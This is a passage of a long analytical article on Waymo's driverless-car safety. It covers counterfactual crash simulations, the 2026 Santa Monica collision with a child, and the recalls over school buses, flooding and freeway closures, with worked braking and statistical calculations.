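Slowing several seconds earlier also makes the results less sensitive to errors in the reconstruction, because it leaves a wider margin. In the crash where the impact speed fell to 13 mph, a car that approached at 39 mph and braked at 7 m/s² would have needed another 2.4 metres to stop. At its approach speed, it would have covered that distance in 0.14 seconds. A reconstruction from police records could easily place the other driver's turn 0.14 seconds too early or too late. Some crashes that the simulation counts as avoided had similarly narrow margins and could have been collisions.

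However, this argument works less well for errors that consistently favor the software. Waymo's maps included buildings and trees, but the reconstructions mostly left out other traffic, so other vehicles seldom blocked the simulated car's view. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this. If the missing traffic would have delayed detection, some of the 20 gentle responses might have been emergency stops or collisions. The researchers suggest that the human responders may simply have been inattentive, but the police records can't confirm it.

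An engineer could address the uncertainty by running many versions of each crash, varying the speeds, positions and timing within the limits of the evidence. The result would be a probability of avoiding the crash instead of a single yes or no. Scanlon and colleagues proposed this as future work; in their own study, they varied only the unknown timing of some traffic lights.

### What a record of human crashes leaves out

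Both studies also simplify how other people behave. IIHS removed human drivers, while Waymo kept the other party on a fixed path. Waymo's choice is usually cautious, because real drivers often brake before a collision. But an automated car may change what other drivers do earlier. Someone who turned in front of a speeding driver might have judged the gap correctly if the oncoming car had kept to the speed limit. Others might misjudge what a robotaxi is about to do and make a mistake they would not make around a human driver.

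Crash reports from California suggest that such interactions matter. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 322 crashes involving automated vehicles and found damage most often at the rear. It identifies habitual violations and expectations of certain behavior as significant causes of crashes at junctions. A simulation can test for the effect of those expectations only if the other driver in it has them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (Bellon, 2020), Jack Weast of the driving-technology company Mobileye said that crashes would never reach zero while people still drove.

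Human drivers' crashes are also a poor guide to mistakes that only machines make. Studying the Chandler crashes would not have led anyone to require that a car correctly locate an impact before pulling over, yet Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because it failed to do so. Scanlon and colleagues say that automated cars may fail in different ways from people and that Waymo looks for those failures with other methods, including hazard analysis and large-scale simulated driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues also question whether automated cars could avoid many of the crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

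A less obvious problem is that the sample contains only situations in which a human failed. Two equally safe drivers might each have a random lapse and crash at one junction in a million. If researchers replayed all of the first driver's crashes with the second driver at the wheel, the second would avoid almost every one, because the two would hardly ever have a lapse at the same junction. Replaying the second driver's crashes with the first at the wheel would give the same result, so each driver would look far safer than the other.

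Almost any sober, attentive driver might therefore have matched Waymo's 52 out of 52. The responder score is more informative, because some of those situations would have been difficult for anyone, but it still needs to be compared with a competent human's score in the same simulation. Scanlon and colleagues did not include that comparison, although Waymo has a model of human responses for such purposes. That model became important after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica.

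### Checking against real crashes

The best validation would be to record how Waymo's cars respond on real roads to red-light runners and sudden left turns, then test whether the simulator predicts the same outcomes. Crash rates offer a less direct check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways.

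Crash rates for Waymo and human drivers were hard to compare because companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, whereas people often don't report crashes at all. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which gave 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06.

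The pattern broadly matches the Chandler simulations. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles at a rate 91 percent lower than human drivers did, though this is based on only two crashes. They were hit from behind at a rate 40 percent lower, but the confidence interval runs from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher, so there may be no real difference. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. Scanlon and colleagues had expected most of the remaining crashes to start with somebody else's mistake.

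A reduction of 68 percent is also about twice what IIHS estimated in 2020 for cars that improved only on perception and incapacity. Waymo's cars probably avoid many planning errors too, as PAVE predicted. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one covers the whole country and a future without human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes, so even within the same cities the two groups may have driven on different streets. The results also cover no other company, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

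Fifty million miles is far too little to compare rates of fatal crashes, the subject of the Chandler study. Waymo's cars had none in that distance, but the human rate in the same areas would produce only about 1.1. An average human driver would have about a one in three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that showing a statistically significant effect on deaths would take more than 10 billion miles, over 200 times the distance in the IIHS comparison.

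## The child struck in Santa Monica, 2026, and the choice of comparison driver

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl as she hurried across a street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, whereas a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

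The Chandler study lacked this kind of comparison with a competent driver. But Waymo's hypothetical driver is already going 17 mph past a queue of vehicles near a school, so the comparison doesn't address whether a careful driver would have been going that fast.

### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released in March and described by the board as preliminary. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, and it turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queueing for the stop sign at the corner. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, moved towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban.

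The Waymo car braked but hit the child near its right headlight. She had come from its left and was almost across its path, so a car arriving a few tenths of a second later might have missed her. She fell, then walked to the kerb. Unlike Cruise's robotaxi, the car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

NHTSA (2026) opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January and described the scene differently. It said the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB, which had video from the car and from a school surveillance camera, places the SUV in the queue at the stop sign. An engineer who relied on NHTSA's description might write a rule about double-parked vehicles that would not cover such a queue, where parents may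 well let their children out.

### How the comparison driver reacts

Waymo did not name the model behind its 14 mph figure. It was very probably NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", which Waymo (2022) had introduced in two papers on comparing its cars with human drivers. The NIEON driver is sober and awake, and always watches the danger as it develops. Nobody drives like that all the time, so the model is a stricter standard than the average motorist.

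Simpler models give every driver a fixed reaction time, such as 1.5 seconds for a surprise. Real drivers respond sooner when a danger develops quickly and later when it builds up gradually. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, explain this as a change of belief. Someone following another car expects it to keep going. If it brakes for no obvious reason, evidence against that expectation accumulates until the driver acts. Their method predicts the response time in three steps:

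1. Mark T1, when the driver could first see something that contradicts the expectation, such as surprising brake lights.
2. Mark T2, when the danger has become plain. For a braking car ahead, this is when the angle it fills in the driver's view is growing by 0.05 radians per second.
3. Put the interval between them into a formula fitted to real drivers.

For rear-end conflicts the formula, in seconds from T1, is:

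response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × (T2 − T1)

The formula gives a response time of 0.63 seconds for a danger that is obvious at once and 1.57 seconds for one that takes two seconds to become obvious. Engström and colleagues fitted it to 36 crashes and near-crashes in which an unimpaired driver was watching the road, then used it to predict the average response times in four simulator experiments, which ranged from about one second to more than three. Although four averages are a small test, the formula explained a respectable 62 percent of the variation.

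Waymo has fitted similar models for other kinds of conflict. When a child runs out from behind a vehicle, T1 would be roughly the moment she comes into view, and T2 would follow soon after.

Once the NIEON driver responds, its deceleration rises at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², so it reaches full braking in a little under 0.3 seconds. Waymo's researchers took these figures from human drivers' crashes and near-crashes. They also simulate braking while swerving to either side, and discard any swerve that would leave the road or hit a fixed object.

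### NIEON in the Chandler crashes

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) put this driver into the 16 reconstructed Chandler crashes in which the simulated Waymo car had needed to brake or steer urgently because of someone else's mistake.

| Outcome in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collision prevented | 12 | 10 |
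| Collision less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Collision no less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in estimated serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's software did better than the NIEON driver mostly because it responded earlier. The NIEON driver had not started to brake or steer before impact in three of its six collisions.

All of the difference came from vehicles turning left across the car's path. In the seven conflicts that involved pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming vehicles, the software and the model both avoided every collision. The study is therefore some evidence that Waymo's software does better than an attentive human at junctions, but it contains no case in which only one of the two avoided hitting a pedestrian.

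In one collision, the NIEON driver did slightly worse than the human who had crashed. The human had been driving just below the speed limit, while the model was driving at the limit because the Waymo car was. NIEON is always given the Waymo car's speed and position up to the start of the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues state that their results therefore cover only the response to an emergency. They say the model leaves out, among other things, how a driver handles places where somebody could be hidden from view, as the Waymo car had to on 24th Street.

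### Braking sooner or arriving slower

Waymo published speeds for the Santa Monica crash but not the distances, response times or braking rates behind them, so the following figures are only an illustration. They assume steady braking at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's design at Tempe, and an impact speed of 6 mph.

Slowing from 17 to 6 mph (7.6 to 2.7 m/s) takes:

(7.6² − 2.7²) / (2 × 7) ≈ 3.6 metres

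Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The attentive human would have covered the other 2.3 metres at 17 mph, in 0.3 seconds. If Waymo's figures are right, its car's whole advantage over the human came from braking about 0.3 seconds sooner.

The same 3.6 metres of braking would have been enough to stop a slightly slower car. The highest speed from which it could have stopped is:

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

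This result holds for any steady deceleration, as long as the car starts braking in the same place. At 15 mph, the car would have stopped about 40 centimetres short of the girl.

Estimating what the human driver would have done at lower speeds requires a response time. The shortest in the published formula is 0.63 seconds, although Engström and colleagues fitted the formula to rear-end conflicts. Using that value puts the car about 6 metres from the point of impact when the girl came into view.

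| Speed on approach | Waymo car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits her at 6 mph | hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops | hits her at about 10 mph |
| 13 mph | stops | just stops |

An attentive human approaching at 13 mph would have avoided the collision, whereas Waymo's car, which reacts faster, did not avoid it at 17 mph. Assuming a longer human response time would raise the 13 mph figure slightly, because the girl would need to have come into view further away for the impact speed to still be 14 mph.

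### Where the counterfactual should begin

A counterfactual that begins when the girl comes into view fixes the car's initial speed at 17 mph. Only the reaction time and the braking can vary, so any requirement derived from it concerns fast reactions. Waymo's car appears to have met that requirement comfortably, so by this analysis the incident reveals no missing capability.

If the counterfactual begins on the approach, the car's speed can change too. The car is then required to pass a queue of cars near a school slowly enough to stop for a child who runs out, which it did not do. Both counterfactuals may be correct about the same crash, so Waymo can truthfully say its car did better than an attentive human would have and still need to lower the car's speed on approaches like this one.

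NHTSA is investigating questions that the 14 mph figure doesn't resolve. It wants to know whether the car approached with "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It will also examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, especially at drop-off and pick-up times, and whether they keep to posted speed limits.

An investigator could go back even further, for example to a counterfactual in which Waymo kept its cars off the street during drop-off. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, in a copy published as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), records that the car was within its permitted operating conditions, so narrowing those conditions is another possible remedy. But the further back the counterfactual starts, the more changes pass the but-for test despite being irrelevant, such as the previous passenger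 taking a minute longer to get out.

The analysis can reasonably start at the point where the driver first had information that called for driving differently. On 24th Street, that was well before the girl appeared. The car had just stopped in front of the school during drop-off, and a line of vehicles was waiting in the opposite lane. Starting there also helps guard against hindsight, because the case for slowing down depends only on what the car could have detected at the time.

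Driving at 13 mph instead of 17 adds only about four seconds over 100 metres, and easing off early is much less likely to cause a rear-end collision than braking hard for a false alarm. The total delay would be far greater if the car slowed beside every row of parked vehicles in a city. A usable requirement therefore has to specify when the car should slow, using conditions such as school hours, a street near a school, and stopped vehicles that could hide a child.

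It also needs a standard that applies beyond this crash. On the assumptions above, the Waymo car could have stopped from about 16 mph for a child who came into view 6 metres ahead. To stop in time for a child who appeared 4 metres ahead, it could be going no faster than about 12 mph. Choosing the right distance requires data on how children emerge from between vehicles, which a single incident cannot supply.

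Waymo could fairly reply that 17 mph was already cautious where the speed limit was 25. Investigators could measure whether careful people drive more slowly there by recording speeds past the queue on ordinary school mornings. If most drivers went 20 mph, the Waymo car's lower speed would count in its favor, but it would not establish that 17 mph was slow enough.

### A comparison driver built by the company

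Waymo, the company under investigation, built the model, chose the comparison and published the result. There are still good reasons to take the model seriously. Waymo has published its reasoning, the rear-end formula and the braking limits, so an outsider can see roughly how the modeled driver behaves. It also chose a driver who never looks away, although a comparison with an average motorist, who is sometimes distracted, would have made its car look better.

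Regulators also need comparison drivers. UN rules for automated driving require a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human, and provide two models of such a driver for deciding which crashes were preventable. Those models need checking as much as Waymo's does. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) set out to check how competent and careful the UN models really are.

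The objections are partly about independence. Waymo employees alone wrote the response-time paper and the comparison on the Chandler crashes. Waymo called the model peer-reviewed, which fairly describes the method. The response-time paper appeared in a journal in 2024, and SAE, the engineering society, published the Chandler comparison in April 2026. But peer review of a method does not cover each later use of it, and Waymo released no calculation for Santa Monica to review.

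The calculation is also very sensitive to when T1 occurred, which a person has to judge from the recording. In the response-time study, two people marked each event separately. They discussed differences of 0.3 seconds or more, and the first person settled smaller ones. That is sensible for fitting a formula to many events, but in Santa Monica 0.3 seconds is the difference between hitting the girl at 6 mph and hitting her at 14 mph.

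Attentive people also differ in how quickly they respond, while NIEON gives a single response time for each situation. In the illustration, a human who braked a tenth of a second earlier would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, and one who braked a tenth of a second later would have hit her at about 16 mph. Reporting a range would have been more honest than reporting one number. The comparison would probably still have favored Waymo's car, since a human would have had to brake 0.3 seconds earlier than the model to match the car.

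Waymo's choice of starting point is a bigger problem than any bias in the response times. Even if an independent laboratory rebuilt NIEON with perfect data, the modeled driver would still approach at 17 mph because the Waymo car did. The same limit applies to Waymo's collision avoidance testing, which also uses a reference model. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe this testing as a way to evaluate the software in emergencies that other road users create. A car could pass every such test and still enter emergencies that a more cautious driver would avoid.

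In June 2026, Waymo introduced a model that might fill this gap (Waymo, 2026). ReD, short for Reference Driver, simulates how a careful person keeps revising their beliefs about what others will do and then chooses whether to brake, swerve or both. The company says ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. ReD does not need people to mark T1 and T2 by hand, and Waymo offers the research code to academics under a non-commercial licence.

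*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026) is somewhat more independent than NIEON, with four authors at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology. Its preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), compares the model with human data in rear-end, lane-incursion and junction conflicts. When the researchers removed the gradual build-up of evidence from the model, the simulated driver responded far faster than people do, and it mostly failed to avoid a collision when another vehicle drifted only partly into its lane. This supports the account of response times that NIEON is based on.

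These comparisons concern how people get out of a conflict. To use ReD to answer NHTSA's question, someone would have to establish that it slows down near schools as careful drivers do, then start it at the corner of Pearl Street and measure its speed when it reaches the queue. Waymo's announcement does not report such a test. With the code available, outside researchers could attempt one, though they would need Waymo's recording of the scene to reproduce this crash closely.

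### What the investigations have still to settle

As of early September 2026, the NTSB was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined a probable cause. It intends to issue recommendations. Its usual timetable would put the final report between January 2027 and January 2028. Waymo is a party to the investigation, so the board is well placed to ask it for the calculation behind the 14 mph figure and repeat that calculation with other assumptions.

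NHTSA's evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system and includes what the car did after the impact. The agency aimed to complete it in late September 2026. Bloomberg's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) describes the case as the second recent probe of Waymo's behavior near children. NHTSA was already examining how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses.

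When the agencies first described the crash, neither had published the car's speed a few seconds earlier. That speed matters because the impact was about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a stretch with a 15 mph limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. The car may have been, but it could also have left the slower stretch at exactly 15 mph and accelerated gently, at about 1 m/s², to reach 17 mph by the time the girl came into view.

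The car's speed log would show which of the two possibilities is correct, and each has a different remedy. If the car was speeding in the 15 mph zone, Waymo has to make it obey the existing limit. If it was obeying the limit and sped up as soon as the limit allowed, the software needs to recognise that the danger continued beyond the zone.

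## Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooded roads and closed freeways, 2025–2026

NHTSA had already been investigating Waymo over school buses for three months when one of its cars hit the girl in Santa Monica. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past buses with their lights flashing and stop arms out.

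In November 2025 Waymo changed the software in all its driverless cars to remove the cause it had found. It could start learning whether the change worked the next morning, when its cars met more school buses. After a single fatal crash, investigators may wait years to learn whether a remedy works, because the same circumstances seldom return.

### A car that moved to get out of the way

The investigation began with an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's October 2025 description, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm on the bus's other side.

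Waymo explained the cause that December in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the NHTSA form on which a manufacturer describes a defect. The cars had a feature to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo completed a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet was using it by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

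Both the feature and the new predictions were necessary to cause the behavior: the feature gave the car a reason to move for a bus that it seemed to be blocking, and the new predictions led it to determine that it was blocking one. Waymo had real-world evidence that the predictions were necessary, because earlier releases contained the feature and did not produce the behavior. But a release usually changes many things at once, so this is stronger evidence that something in the August release contributed than that the predictions did. Re-running recorded encounters with the feature and the predictions each switched on and off would measure how much each contributed, as researchers have done with learned driving policies. Waymo did not state whether its prediction method is learned.

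Waymo changed the software's priorities so that clearing the way for a bus no longer ranks above staying still when the bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Engineers could instead have broken the combination of this feature and the new predictions by removing the feature, but then cars might have blocked buses that were trying to pull out. Going back to the old predictions would have lost whatever the new ones improved and left a feature that could misfire after a later change.

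This was probably the best of the three repairs. In Pearl's terms, it has a higher probability of sufficiency than better predictions would, because it keeps the car still even when a prediction is wrong. However, the new priority takes effect only if the software registers that the bus's signals are active.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled software release, and the company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

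### Cases the explanation did not cover

Waymo's own account contains a hint of other causes. Its engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out. If the rate increased, cars had presumably passed some buses before the August release too. The two joint causes explain the rise but not those earlier cases.

The counts also suggest that the fault did not cause every violation. Waymo told NHTSA of 12 citations related to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. By 19 November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools had reported six, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The total of 25 is about twice the number Waymo attributed to the fault. Some of the other 13 may have had the same cause even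 if Waymo had not confirmed it by December, but it is unlikely that all of them did. Atlanta's count starts in May, four months before most of the fleet had the new predictions.

In some of the Atlanta videos, a car slows or stops briefly and then continues, which fits Waymo's description. But at least three times, a car crosses a double yellow line to go around a bus. If the car was behind the bus, it was not in the bus's way, so the feature for priority vehicles is an unlikely explanation. The software may have treated the bus as a parked obstacle, which would require a different repair.

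NHTSA was investigating a broader behavior than the fault Waymo had found. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which NHTSA sent a week before the recall, defined that behavior as passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, is doing so or is finishing, or that has its stop arm out for any reason. The recall covers cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on too early. It does not cover a car that never slowed, which NHTSA's definition would include.

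Describing a defect by its mechanism makes the repair precise, but the manufacturer can then complete the recall while its cars continue to pass school buses for other reasons.

### More violations in Austin

On 24 November, a week after Waymo finished the update, the director of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it had stopped operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin district had requested, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

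Waymo did not suspend its service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent software fixes sufficient. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers".

The violations continued. The district had reported a 20th citation by 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes the video from 19 December, in which a car appears to slow down without stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it. Blad's (2026) *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* reports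 that Atlanta's count had risen from six to nine by late January.

Waymo also met the district and worked with it to collect data on school buses. The company told FOX 7 Austin that the data covered "various light patterns and conditions" and that it was reviewing what it had learned. Data on light patterns help with recognising whether a bus's signals are active, which the November remedy depends on. Waymo would hardly have needed such data just to change the order of two priorities. It did not say that poor recognition had caused the later violations, but it evidently considered this worth investigating.

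### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The best-documented violation after the fix had yet another cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with red lights strobing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction stopped for it. The sequence comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which the board describes as preliminary:

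1. Three other vehicles pass the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sends a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another vehicle passes the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
4. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
5. The Waymo car drives past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it follows.

The November remedy could have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented this, because it keeps a car stopped for a bus with active signals, and the assistant had just told the car that the signals were not active. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software was making way for a priority vehicle.

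The car would have stayed where it was if the assistant had answered "Yes", so Waymo could train its assistants better or give them a clearer or longer view of the bus. The NTSB has not established why this assistant was wrong. The assistant may have had a poor view, or the four vehicles that had already driven past may have made the bus look inactive.

Even careful assistants will make some mistakes, and a large fleet gives them many opportunities. If 2,000 encounters a week led to a question and assistants wrongly answered "No" to one in 1,000, Waymo's cars would pass about two loading buses every week. A requirement to ask a person therefore has to state how often that person may be wrong.

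It would be safer if the cars did not depend on a remote assistant's answer. Waymo could train the software to recognise active signals reliably without help, and the data from Austin might help with that. It could also let an assistant tell a car to stay at any time, but not send it past a school bus until the car's own sensors have registered that the stop arm is folded and the lights are off. This would be safer because a mistaken "No" can send a car past children who are crossing, while a mistaken "Yes" only makes it wait. But cars would sometimes wait behind parked buses, or buses with faulty lights, until somebody came to move them. The Cruise crash supported a similar rule for remote assistants.

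The Waymo car was one of six vehicles that passed the bus that morning, so comparing it with the average driver would set a low standard. Waymo may well be right that its cars drive better than humans, but the law requires every driver to stop, and a company can program a fleet to stop more consistently than a city can persuade its drivers to.

As of March 2026 the NTSB was still investigating this and the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It has not determined a probable cause.

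### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

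NHTSA's statement compares periods of very different lengths, so it doesn't show by itself whether the fix worked. The August release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the query came almost a year after the fix. If cars had passed 20 buses in the eight school weeks before the fix and 25 in the 35 school weeks after it, most of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than two-thirds.

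Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), based on the website's reading of NHTSA's filing, reports that the agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential. The filing lists only eight citations from Austin, far fewer than the school district counted, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference.

Waymo's reply is also hard to interpret, because its cars could illegally pass school buses in a city without the company receiving any citations there. The first case that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September, did not lead to a citation. Atlanta mails notices of violation for passing a school bus, but police there who see a driverless car break the law write a report instead of a citation, because the city's courts cannot process one, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

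Austin had recorded about one violation per school week in December and early January. At that rate, about 20 school weeks without a citation would be next to impossible by chance. If the claim is right and the district kept enforcing the law, something must have improved during the spring. The November remedy was in place throughout both periods, so the improvement would be evidence for whatever Waymo changed afterwards.

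NHTSA's finding that most violations came after the fix is also hard to reconcile with Waymo's claim. If the agency counted all 25 violations that Austin and Atlanta had recorded by the time of the fix, it must have found at least 26 later ones. The two districts had reported only about nine of those by the end of January. The others would have to come from February and March, from other cities, or from incidents that never led to a citation. Alternatively, NHTSA may have counted fewer of the early violations.

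### Why the counts need a number of encounters

Austin's figures are the best available, because every school bus in the district has cameras and the police review the recordings before they issue a violation. But there were too few violations to show whether the fix worked. There were 19 in about 12 weeks of school before the fix, and five between the fix and 12 January, a period with about five weeks of school if the holidays took up three. The weekly rate fell from about 1.6 to 1, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 80 percent to a rise of about 75 percent.

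A longer record would narrow that range, but a weekly count would still mix up how the cars behave with how often they meet a bus. If Waymo's cars met 500 stopped buses a week in Austin before the fix and 1,000 after it, the same number of violations would mean that the software had become twice as good. The useful measure is:

violation rate = buses passed illegally / stopped buses encountered

Waymo has the information to calculate this. Blad quotes Peña as saying in January that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States". That is too vague to calculate a national rate, let alone rates for Austin before and after the fix. In its information request, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but neither has published the answer.

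The same gap affects the comparison with human drivers. FOX 7 Austin reported that Austin's school police had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, and that 24 of them, about one in 290, went to Waymo. If the figures cover the same period, Waymo's cars did better than the average driver only if they accounted for more than one in 290 of all encounters with stopped school buses.

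Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school police, said that about 98 percent of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive another, whereas Waymo received 24. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a fleet meets far more school buses than a single driver does. But a fleet should still improve faster than a population of drivers, because Waymo can use one recording to correct every car it owns, while a driver who gets a fine can correct only his own driving. Repeated violations after an update therefore suggest that the company has either not found all the causes or not managed to remove them.

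### Telling a failed remedy from a remaining cause

A remedy has failed and needs repair if the cause it was meant to remove is still producing incidents. If that cause is gone but cars pass school buses for other reasons, the remedy worked but the diagnosis was incomplete, and engineers need to add another remedy while keeping the old one. They should be able to tell which case applies from the logs of each later incident.

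| What the log shows | Verdict on the November remedy | What the car still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The software registered active signals, then moved to clear the way | It failed | A priority for staying still that nothing overrides |
| The software did not register the signals | It had no chance to work | Recognition of the signals from more angles and in more kinds of light |
| A remote assistant said the signals were off | It had no chance to work | A rule against moving on that answer alone |
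| The car registered the signals too late to stop | It had no chance to work | Earlier detection, or a slower approach to buses |
| The updated software introduced a new fault | It may have caused the incident | Tests of what else an update changes |

Going by the NTSB's account, the incident of 12 January fits the row on remote assistants. The causes of the other violations are not public. NHTSA is in a good position to find them, because it asked Waymo for video from each car, a rendering of the car's planned and predicted paths, any contact with a remote assistant, and an explanation of the software's decision.

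Waymo told NHTSA that, besides the new priority, the November release included "other enhancements" to behavior around school buses. If violations fell afterwards, these changes may be part of the reason, so the fall wouldn't show the effect of the new priority alone. Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash had the same weakness.

The difference between a failed remedy and an incomplete diagnosis matters much less to the district, which had asked for cars that do not pass its buses. Children are in the same danger whichever fault causes a car to pass. A regulator could reasonably agree and find the recall inadequate even if the new priority has worked every time.

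Checking whether a failure recurs is still a better test of a derived requirement than replaying the original incident, because Waymo's engineers could not choose which buses the cars would meet next. The serious drawback is that these new encounters involved real children. The Independent reported that children were visible in the video of seven of the 22 violations that Austin's cameras had recorded by early January.

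### Floodwater and closed freeways

In the spring of 2026, Waymo dealt with two other faults differently, by keeping its cars away from the dangerous conditions while it worked on the software.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop operating at times and in places where a car was more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It then recalled 3,791 vehicles.

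The software had detected the water, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The car needed to stop for water it could not safely cross, without stopping on a fast road for every shallow puddle. That probably requires a way to judge depth, or at least a careful rule for uncertain cases. It is hard to tell from a single incident where to set the threshold for stopping.

In May Waymo was still developing the final remedy. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report. A restriction counts as an interim remedy, but the manufacturer still has to describe how it will correct the defect.

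The freeway recall took longer to finalize. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes.

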